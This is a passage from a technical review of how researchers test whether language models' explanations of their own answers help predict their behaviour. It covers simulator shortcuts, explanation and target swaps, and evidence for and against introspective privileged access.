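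The explanations may still have contained information about the targets, but they added little to the ten target answers the simulator already had. The result also comes from two small models from 2023, whose written reasoning was probably much worse than that of current models.

### Simulators that solve the task

Withholding explanations at test time prevents one kind of leakage, but the simulator can still ignore the target model and solve the task itself. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *ConSim*, where they used language models to evaluate concept-based explanations. These explanations split a classifier's activations into components, describe each component in words and report how strongly it counts for or against each class. For a classifier that identifies people's occupations from short biographies, one concept supporting "dentist" was described by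 words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth".

The simulator first reads a description of the task, with or without the concepts that matter for each class. It then studies 20 texts with the target's predictions, and predicts the target's output on 20 new texts without explanations. The researchers select the 40 texts so that the target misclassified half of them. When GPT-4o-mini was the simulator and saw the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its score.

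Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this failure in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* on six datasets, with four open models as simulators. They tested two further kinds of explanation, lists of influential words and written rationales, and compared seven prompts that all included the task description and class names.

| Prompt | Target's predictions on 20 texts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
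| Class names only | No | None |
| Examples only | Yes | None |
| Concepts only | No | Concepts for each class |
| Concepts and examples | Yes | Concepts for each class |
| Detailed concepts | Yes | Concepts for each class and each example |
| Influential words | Yes | Important words in each example |
| Rationales | Yes | Written reasons for each example |

With class names only, the simulator had no information about the target, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is surprising because half of the test texts were ones that the target had misclassified. The score is an average over the two halves:

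score = ½ × (share matched where the target was right) + ½ × (share matched where the target was wrong)

A simulator that always gave the correct class would match the target on all of the first half, where the target is right, and on none of the second, where it is wrong, for a score of 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matches all of the first half must also match 40% of the target's errors, and one that matches 90% of the first half must match 50% of them.

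Balancing right and wrong predictions therefore removes the advantage of knowing the correct answers, but a simulator can still benefit if the same texts are hard for it and the target. On a task with two classes, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. A simulator that matches 90% of the target's right predictions and flips a coin on every text the target gets wrong would score (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. It would need no information about the target's errors except, in effect, that they fall on hard texts. With three classes, random guessing would match only a third of the errors, and the score would be about 0.62. A higher score would suggest that the simulator also tends to choose the same wrong class as the target.

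The film reviews in the IMDB dataset show the opposite pattern. Given only the class names, every simulator identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. Its agreement with the target was therefore close to 50%, as expected from a simulator that solves the task and ignores the target. Agreement stayed between 45% and 53% under every prompt, even when the prompt included 20 of the target's predictions, many of them wrong.

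### Small gains from explanations

Poché and colleagues compared each prompt that included an explanation with a matching prompt without one. Three of the four simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, mostly averaged between 0.64 and 0.68. Concepts generally added one to three percentage points. Influential words significantly raised the score only with Qwen, and rationales did not do so with any of the three. With Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest simulator, most explanations significantly lowered the score.

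The content of the explanations often seemed to matter little. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words related to dentistry. Another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class, which is little help in understanding how the classifier recognises dentists. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Averaged over all datasets and simulators, predictions under any two prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, even when one prompt contained only class names.

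These results may mean that the explanations contain little the simulator does not already know, or that they contain useful information the simulator fails to use because solving the task is easier than working out what another model would do. Poché and colleagues favour a version of the second interpretation, which they call the shortcut hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the simulator's predictions depend mainly on its prior knowledge of the task, and explanations change them only slightly.

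Their evidence fits this hypothesis but does not rule out the first possibility. The clearest gains came on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could rely less on solving the task. But these texts also left more room for improvement, so useful explanations should have helped most there anyway. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues say that their results do not establish that simulators fail to use explanations, and the small but significant gains suggest that they use them to some extent.

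### Hidden class names

ConSim addresses the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator that recognises a biography as a surgeon's still has to work out which label the target uses for surgeons. With only the anonymous labels, it should do no better than chance. With the class names hidden, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's score.

But the simulator might improve because the explanations reveal what the labels mean. If the explanation for Class_0 mentions teeth and dentistry, the simulator can infer that Class_0 means "dentist" and go back to solving the task. This differs from the leakage that Hase and colleagues studied, in which the explanation reveals the target's answer on a test item.

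To test for this, Poché and colleagues created an explanation in which each concept is just the name of a class, so the explanation for "surgeon" is the concept "surgeon". When the real class names were visible, this explanation changed the score by only 0.002 on average, compared with no explanation. When the names were hidden, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real concept explanation method.

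The best real method improved the score by about 0.116, but an explanation containing nothing about how the target works improved it by more. The whole 0.116 could therefore have come from decoding the labels, though this doesn't prove that it did. Also replacing the class names inside the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms and related words could give them away.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind whenever a study hides class names, so that a method gets no credit for leakage alone. They also recommend including more of the target's errors, to put more weight on behaviour specific to the target, and choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably capable ones, report results for each separately, and repeat the tests often enough to get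 stable estimates. They should report effect sizes as well as significance.

Adding more errors would expose simulators that just give the correct answers, as they did on IMDB. It would do less to expose simulators that make the same errors as the target, so the score simulators get from class names alone is worth reporting too. The study used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning. Larger models may be better at setting aside their own answers and imitating a target.

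### Explanations that teach the task

Even when a study has a no-explanation baseline, prevents leakage and finds a large gain, the explanation may have helped the simulator by teaching it the task. Mills and colleagues give the example of a method that responds to calculus questions by explaining calculus. If the target usually gets the questions right, these explanations will help a simulator predict its answers, even though the method uses no information about the target.

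An explanation that teaches the simulator how to do the task could substantially improve its predictions of the target. Suppose the target answers 90% of open-ended calculus questions correctly and the simulator can solve 60% by itself. If their mistakes are independent and their wrong answers never coincide, the simulator will match the target on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the questions. If the explanation enables the simulator to solve 85%, the match rises to 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation would credit it with a gain of 22.5 percentage points.

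Using equal numbers of questions that the target answered correctly and incorrectly helps when each question has two choices. A simulator that solves the same proportion of questions in both halves will match the target 50% of the time, whether that proportion is 60% or 85%, because each extra correct answer adds a match in one half and removes one in the other. Balancing does not work for open-ended questions. Solving more of those adds matches where the target was right but removes almost none where it was wrong, since the simulator would rarely have given the same wrong answer anyway.

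Using questions without right answers, as ALMANACS does, prevents the simulator from predicting the target's answers by working out the correct ones. But an explanation can still help by teaching the simulator how language models usually behave. For example, a statement that AI assistants tend to refuse harmful requests would improve predictions about most assistants, so an improvement over a baseline without the explanation doesn't show that the explanation is specific to the target. One way to test this is to replace the explanation with one that a different model wrote.

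## Is an explanation less useful when a different model writes it?

In an explanation swap, researchers keep the target's answer but replace its explanation with one another model wrote for the same answer, then measure how much worse the simulator's predictions get. If they get much worse, the original explanation probably contained something specific to the target.

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on models from five families, after measuring how much the targets' own explanations helped.

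### The gain from a model's own explanation

The 18 targets came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each target chose between two answers to each question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its choice. The questions came from seven tabular datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees, incomes, bank customers and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

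The researchers paired each question with another that differed in at most two features, such as an employee's education and length of service. They took the second question from the existing data to avoid implausible cases, such as an executive on a very low salary. For the moral dilemmas, they instead paired scenarios that involved the same kinds of people in different numbers. This gave 7,000 pairs.

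Five language models acted as simulators. Each saw the target's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the new one, without the explanation and then with it. The researchers summarised the results as normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The NSG is the share of the simulators' errors that the explanations remove, minus any new errors they cause. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%, a gain of 10.26 percentage points out of a possible 28.82. The NSG is therefore 35.6%.

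All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Even perfect explanations would not bring NSG to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that a simulator that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to each question would reach 77.8%.

Knowing the right answers would not have been enough to get these results. Qwen 3 32B answered only about 55% of questions correctly in the six datasets that have right answers, so an answer key would have predicted its answers less accurately than the simulators did without explanations.

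But the explanations also corrected a general error. When the target's answer stayed the same, simulators without explanations predicted that it would change between 17% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 39% (Qwen 3 32B) of the time. With explanations, the range fell to 12–20%. An explanation could have this effect by making the original answer look well supported, even if it misdescribed how the target had decided. Another model's explanation might do this just as well.

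### The effect of swapping explanations

For the swap, the researchers used the top three models from each family. They took each replacement explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer as the target.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for two years or less, while Claude stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the new question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

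The average effect was much smaller.

| Target family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage of own explanations, in points (95% interval) | Share of the gain kept after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
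| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that plausible explanations don't all help equally. But another model's explanations provided about nine tenths as much gain. If simulators are right 72% of the time without explanations, a three-point advantage in NSG amounts to about eight more correct predictions per 1,000.

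The nine tenths may still be true of the target. If two models both rely heavily on a patient's chest pain, an accurate account of one is also accurate for the other. So a small loss from swapping could mean that the explanations are generic, or that the models decide in similar ways.

It would help to distinguish these possibilities if we looked separately at the new questions that the two models answer differently. If the models' own explanations are accurate, they should have a large advantage on those questions, as in the saleswoman example. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a related filter when they train models to give more faithful reasoning. They keep model-written questions on which the target and the simulator disagree, so the simulator cannot succeed by giving its own answer.

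The advantage of a model's own explanations also varied with the models and the dataset. When Mayne and colleagues included the weaker models in each family, the replacement explanations kept 84% of the gain for Qwen 3 and 97% for Gemma 3. The advantage was 4.6 points on the breast cancer dataset and 0.9 points on the moral dilemmas.

The advantage was larger when the researchers swapped explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, ranging from 3.4 to 8.9 points across four levels of reasoning. In the 8.9-point case, replacing GPT-5.2's explanations with Claude's reduced the NSG by more than a quarter, from 31.6% to 22.7%. That estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 4.5 to 13.2 points.

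### Target-specific information and privileged access

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. They compare the target with an outside model that can see only the target's inputs and outputs. But the models that wrote the replacement explanations had much less information about the target. Each was explaining its own answer and had not studied the target's record, and its only connection to the target was that both had given the same answer.

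An observer who knew GPT-5.2's past predictions about employees might have noticed how much weight it gives to length of service and written an equally useful explanation. The swap therefore shows that the explanations contain some information specific to the target, but it doesn't rule out that an outside observer could have supplied that information.

In a summary on the online forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models may be relying on facts they learned about their own behaviour during training, rather than introspecting on how they reached a particular decision. An observer might be able to learn the same facts from the target's record.

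Reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they answer, could also explain part of the advantage, but they don't seem to explain all of it. A target could base its explanation on its trace, and an observer who could read it might do equally well. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce separate traces, still had an advantage of 1.7 points, or 0.8 with the weaker models included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept an advantage with reasoning turned off.

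Even with reasoning turned off, a similar effect could occur within the explanation itself. The researchers randomly varied whether the target answered before or after explaining. An explanation that came first could have served as the reasoning that led to the answer. It would then show a simulator how the target tends to reason about such cases, without the target having to look back on a decision. Testing only explanations that followed an answer would remove this possibility.

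The choice of simulators may also have affected the comparison. A simulator might understand explanations from its own model family unusually well, so the researchers excluded related simulators. Their main text says they excluded the families of both the target and the explainer, but the formula in their appendix excludes only the explainer's family. With that formula, the two conditions could use different simulators.

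For a Qwen 3 target, the formula leaves out the Qwen simulator when the target explains itself but includes it when another family explains the target. Qwen was the least accurate of the five simulators, so leaving it out would make Qwen 3's self-explanations look better. A rough calculation from the simulators' average accuracies suggests that this mismatch could account for most or all of Qwen 3's advantage. But it would make little difference for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and would make Gemini 3's self-explanations look worse, so it can't explain why all five families had an advantage.

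Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the simulators did not see the target's original answer. Explanations from all the Qwen 3 models still helped, but this is a weaker test because part of the gain comes from learning the original answer. The gain was largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main test. This model gave almost the same answer throughout each dataset, so simulators could learn a lot from one of its answers.

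A test of privileged access would need to give the simulator more of the target's record. ALMANACS did this with much weaker targets, and explanations added little. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction when they trained models on their prompt-editing task. An explainer's success depended at least as much on its general capability as on whether it was predicting itself.

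### Explanations that mislead every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and between 6% and 9% for most of the larger models. If simulators were right 81% of the time and made independent mistakes, all five would be wrong in only about one in 4,000 cases.

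The simulators therefore tend to make the same mistakes, but the explanations may not cause them. The definition does not require any simulator to have been right before it read the explanation. The simulators might already have shared a wrong expectation, or the target might have answered inconsistently.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car could continue ahead and kill four men inside it or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead and gave as one reason that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation for the first.

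Swapping these two explanations would probably have made no difference to the simulators. The swap can't detect an inaccurate explanation if other models give the same one.

### Hong and Roth's two studies

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports larger gains from explanations than Mayne and colleagues found, but Hong and Roth did not swap in explanations from a different model. Their target models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explained their answers. Simulators then predicted the targets' answers to related questions, with and without the explanations.

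Hong and Roth created the related questions in seven ways and compared a weaker simulator with a stronger one. They also measured how often simulators repeated the target's original answer. These controls show whether the benefit depends on the questions or the simulator, but not whether another model's explanation would have worked equally well.

On average, explanations raised the score by about 30 percentage points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger one. Much of the gain came from the simulators guessing more often, since the researchers counted declining to guess as a wrong prediction.

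The weaker simulator's results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, on related questions that GPT-4 had written, show how much this matters.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Overall score | 47.6% | 80.7% |

If the simulator had flipped a coin whenever it made no guess, its expected scores would have been 69.3% and 85.0%, and the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

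Hong and Roth also asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, and the volunteers had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

In their later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth did swap explanations. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages did not answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Giving GPT-5-mini the model's own step-by-step reasoning increased exact matches by 24.0 percentage points for Llama, 18.4 for Mistral and 22.3 for Qwen.

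When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points. Hong and Roth compare this with the 24.0-point gain from using the same reasoning to predict Llama itself. These two gains differ in which model is being predicted as well as in whether that model wrote the explanation, and some models may be easier to predict from any explanation.

Comparing the gain of 18.2 from Llama's reasoning with the average gain of 20.3 from Mistral and Qwen's own reasoning, for the same two targets, isolates the effect of the explanation. Llama's reasoning provided about 90% of the gain from the targets' own reasoning, close to the share that Mayne and colleagues found. Hong and Roth don't say they limited the swap to cases where both models originally gave the same answer, so some of the 10% shortfall may be due to reasoning that supported a different answer.

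Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part is specific to the model. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that a passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the target would decline to say when the office was founded, instead of giving the date 1890. Any model that read the passage carefully could have supplied that information.

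## What do swapping the target and swapping the explainer each show?

In Mayne and colleagues' explanation swap, the outside models had not studied the target's record. An explainer swap makes the comparison fairer by training the target and an outside model on the same record. A target swap instead changes whose record the explainer studies.

### What each swap keeps fixed

Let S(e→t) be explainer e's score on target t after e has trained on t's record, which is a set of questions with t's answers.

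In a target swap, a researcher trains one copy of an outside model, C, on A's record and another on B's record, then scores both on A. Both copies have the same general ability and the same amount of practice, so if the first does better, it has learned something about A that it could not have learned from B's record.

In an explainer swap, the researcher trains both A and C on A's record and scores both on A. If A does better with the same evidence, it may have privileged access.

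The two tests can give different results, as in this example of scores on A:

| Explainer | Trained on A's record | Trained on B's record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | – |
| C | 70 | 55 |

Swapping the explainer makes no difference, since A and C both score 70 after training on A's record. But swapping the target makes a difference of 15 points, so C has learned a good deal about A. A null result on an explainer swap therefore doesn't mean that the explainers model only the task. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen could predict Llama's successes as well as Llama could, which is evidence against privileged access. They would have needed a target swap to tell whether either model had learned anything specific to Llama.

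Scoring both copies of C on A is better than training one copy on A and scoring it on both A and B, because B may just be easier to predict. The choice of B also matters. If A and B behave alike on most questions, C will learn nearly the same things from either one's records, and the swap will show little difference even if C has learned A's habits well.

### A contrast that cancels general strength

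An explainer swap in one direction can mislead if one model is a better predictor in general. Suppose A and B both train on A's record, and A scores 70 while B scores 60. A may have privileged access, or it may be a stronger model that would beat B at predicting anything. The researcher can check by training both models on B's record as well. Here is one possible result:

| Explainer | Score on A | Score on B |
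|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 68 |
| B | 60 | 58 |

A beats B by 10 points on both targets, so there is no sign that predicting itself gave A an advantage. Here is another:

| Explainer | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 62 |

A's lead on itself is still 10 points, but now B is better at predicting B. A single number captures the difference between the two cases:

contrast = S(A→A) + S(B→B) − S(B→A) − S(A→B)

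In the first case it is 70 + 58 − 60 − 68 = 0. In the second it is 70 + 62 − 60 − 60 = 12.

To see why this works, suppose each score is the sum of the explainer's general strength, how easy the target is to predict, and a bonus if the explainer is predicting itself. Each explainer's strength and each target's ease of prediction are added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave only the two bonuses.

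The contrast doesn't show how much of the total bonus belongs to each model. A contrast of 12 could mean that each model has a bonus of 6 and A is the stronger predictor by 4 points. The same scores would result if A had a bonus of 12, B had none, and B were the stronger predictor by 2 points. The calculation also assumes that the stronger model is ahead by the same number of points on both targets, which may be false if one target is so predictable that every explainer scores near the maximum.

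### Questions about hypothetical behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues call the explainer swap "the standard test" for privileged access and trace it to *Looking Inward*, which Binder and colleagues released in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025.

Binder and colleagues asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. In one example, the researchers ask a model for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask it what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The correct prediction is "o". They also asked models whether they would give an even number, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

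The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the prompt. They also made the models predict without written reasoning, so that a model couldn't write "Togo" and then read off the second letter.

They trained each model on about 30,000 of these questions, with the correct answers, from six kinds of task, then tested it on six other kinds. The training tasks included sequences of countries and colours, and the test tasks included sequences of animals.

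A self-trained model learned from its own behaviour, and a cross-trained model learned from the same number and mix of examples of another model's behaviour. Self-prediction training slightly changes how a model behaves, a problem Blandfort and Pawar also encountered. Binder and colleagues therefore taught the cross-trained model using the target's behaviour after self-training, since they would test that version of the target. This should have given the cross-trained model a slight advantage.

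They compared all the results with a majority-answer baseline, which always gives the target's most common answer for each task and property. Zeng and colleagues used a similar dummy predictor.

### Results in both directions

Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as the majority-answer baseline did. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%. Some of this improvement may have come from learning to answer in the required form, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and refusals counted as wrong.

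The explainer swap avoids this problem because both explainers have been through training. It gave these accuracies:

| Explainer | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could. Llama scored 48.5 at predicting Llama, compared with 31.8 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 49.4 at predicting GPT-4o, compared with 36.6 for Llama. The two advantages total 29.5 points, an average of about 15 per model. GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain why Llama beat it at predicting Llama.

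A one-way comparison can also hide an advantage, as it did with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 beat the cross-trained models at predicting itself by only 0.8 points, but it was also a poor predictor of other models. After training on GPT-4o's record, it predicted GPT-4o with 32% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 50%. On GPT-3.5's behaviour, GPT-3.5 scored 38% and GPT-4o scored 37%. The contrast, which is the sum of the two gaps, is therefore 19 points, although all of this advantage may belong to GPT-4o.

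Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how likely they were to give each answer. If a model would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On the animal task, the average error in Llama's probabilities was 8.7 points after self-training, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answers. GPT-4o's error after training on Llama's record was 21.3 points. But on questions about ethical choices, Llama's error was larger than GPT-4o's, at 25.3 points compared with 19.5. An outsider might have done better if its record had included how often Llama gave each answer.

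### A target swap from the same experiment

Binder and colleagues reported how well each model's predictions matched every other model's behaviour, which also allows a target swap. The figures below compare the same explainer after training on different records.

| Explainer | Training record | Accuracy on Llama 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 27% | 50% |
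| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 49% | 27% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted the other better after training on the other's record than after training on their own, by 5 points when GPT-4o predicted Llama and 10 points when Llama predicted GPT-4o. The comparison was similar when a third model's record replaced the predictor's own. After training on GPT-3.5's record, GPT-4o scored 27% on predicting Llama, and Llama scored 30% on predicting GPT-4o.

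So the outside models learned something about their targets, but not much. This matters because the explainer swap depends on the outsider making reasonable use of the record. If it doesn't, the target can predict better than the outsider even when the record contains everything needed to make the predictions.

### Predictions after the target's behaviour changed

A self-trained model might succeed by memorising a description of its past behaviour. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained the self-trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 ordinary prompts with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o behaved on other prompts as well. The new training data contained no hypothetical questions, so the model never saw correct predictions of its new behaviour.

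On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the possibility that the new behaviour was easier to guess. GPT-4 gave similar results. Llama's results were weaker. When it was asked whether its answer would be among certain options, its predictions matched the old behaviour 70% of the time and the new behaviour 30% of the time.

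The result for GPT-4o makes it unlikely that the model relied mainly on a fixed description of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) later found a similar effect when models learned to explain themselves. But the changed-behaviour test had no outside model for comparison, so it doesn't show by itself that only GPT-4o could have predicted the change. Binder and colleagues call it indirect evidence, arguing that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way.

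Models also tended to lose the ability to predict themselves when more than 1,000 examples were used to change their behaviour.

### Failures on longer and unfamiliar tasks

The models did much worse when the answer depended on later parts of a response. After self-training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its response with 62% accuracy, the second with 15% and the third with 9%. Most models also did no better than always giving the most common answer when predicting the name of a story's main character, the length of a text or whether a film review would be positive.

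Self-prediction training also did not make models generally more self-aware. Binder and colleagues compared the self-trained GPT-4o with a control model trained on similar tasks that did not involve predicting itself. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the self-trained model scored 0.48 and the control 0.49. The self-trained model clearly outscored the untrained model, 0.41 to 0.26, on a part of the test where models predict their own output, but this is very close to the training task.

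The self-trained model was also no better at predicting whether it would answer correctly or whether a user's opinion had influenced it. Karvonen and colleagues note that when Binder's team asked models whether a hint had changed their answers, the explainer swap showed no privileged access. People overseeing AI systems would most like models to answer these kinds of questions about themselves.

### Too little data and other explanations

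To test whether the outside model needed more examples, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.2% with 10,000 examples and then stopped improving. When GPT-4o was trained to predict GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, whereas GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

This is good evidence that more examples of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, but weaker evidence that no outsider could close it. All the examples came from the same six kinds of task, and a different training method or a much stronger model might have learned more from them. However, unfamiliar test tasks can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama also had an advantage in predicting themselves on new prompts from the training tasks.

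The wording of the questions may also have put the outside models at a disadvantage, because they had to predict another model's behaviour by answering questions about what "you" would do. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the study, and the researchers replied that they had not yet tested it. In the published version, they replaced "you" with "another model" when GPT-4o was predicting GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, far below GPT-4's self-prediction accuracy of 48.6%.

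The target could also have started with more knowledge of itself, perhaps from text in its original training data. Binder and colleagues reply that untrained models predicted themselves poorly. This is only partly convincing, because the untrained models often refused, which lowered their scores. Self-training might also have made the targets more predictable, so Binder and colleagues chose test prompts for which the models' responses were about equally varied before and after training. The self-prediction advantage remained.

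### Similarity between explainer and target

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the harder problem that models may be better at predicting models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, so an advantage in self-prediction could be an extreme case of this effect.

The two-way contrast doesn't remove this effect. Suppose there is no special bonus for predicting oneself, but similarity adds k points multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. A model's similarity to itself is 1, so the contrast is:

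contrast = 2k × (1 − similarity of A and B)

If k is 30 and the similarity of A and B is 0.5, the contrast is 30 points, about what Binder and colleagues found. They deliberately chose models that behaved differently, which would make a similarity effect larger.

Song and colleagues propose measuring how prediction improves with similarity across many pairs of models, then checking whether models predict themselves better than this trend implies. Pairs of near-identical models are especially useful because, if a model predicts itself much better than it predicts the other, similarity is a poor explanation for the gap.

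They tried this on 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In one experiment, they gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They calculated which sentence each model was more likely to produce, and separately asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

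Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they found no further advantage when they compared the answers with the model's own probabilities. This shows that a self-advantage between two rather different models is weak evidence of privileged access. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models needed training before they could predict themselves well, because Song and colleagues used no such training and asked about grammar.

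Binder's results give some support to the similarity explanation. The contrast is about 30 points for GPT-4o and Llama, and about 22 for GPT-4o and GPT-4, which come from the same developer and are probably more alike. The similarity explanation predicts a smaller contrast for more similar models, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models trained as explainers are better at explaining models similar to themselves.

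### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, internally working out how it would respond to the prompt and then the requested property of that response. This would explain why the models struggled with later words and long stories, since they had to predict without writing anything first. A model that knew it disliked violent films could instead predict that its review of one would be negative without composing the review.

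Self-simulation can produce a large contrast even if neither model learns anything about the other. Suppose A and B ignore the records, work out their own responses perfectly, and report the requested property. If their responses share that property 60% of the time, each scores 100 on itself and 60 on the other. The contrast is 80, but a target swap would show no difference because neither model used the records.

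The cross-trained models behaved partly like this. After training on Llama's record, GPT-4o's predictions matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and GPT-4o's own behaviour 42% of the time. All nine cross-trained models made predictions that matched their own behaviour better than that of the model they were trained to predict. Llama's accuracy on itself was 30% before training, 45% after training on GPT-4o's record and 49% after training on its own. Some models' behaviour may be easier to predict, so these figures aren't perfectly comparable. But they suggest that training mostly taught the models how to answer the questions, and that they still largely predicted their own behaviour.

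Several readers of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* raised a related objection, suggesting that training had taught the models to treat the question "what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the answer?" A model would naturally agree with itself about the answer, so it wouldn't need to know anything about itself. The researchers replied that the model still has to extract a property from a response it hasn't written, and that success was not inevitable, since untrained models did poorly. They also argued that a model which correctly predicts it would choose the wealth-seeking option has reported something true about itself, even if it does so by simulation.

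The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. Self-simulation qualifies under Binder's definition if an outsider with the same evidence can't match it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that self-simulation involves privileged access, but they think introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. They compare self-simulation to judging the sentiment of a text, which depends on a model's internal states but doesn't require the model to know anything about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves because they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but finds no evidence here that they are aware of their own processing.

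Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter comparison in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Self-simulation would probably fail this test on Binder's questions, because a third party could give the target the original prompt and read the second letter of its response.

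## Are models trained to explain themselves better at it than other models?

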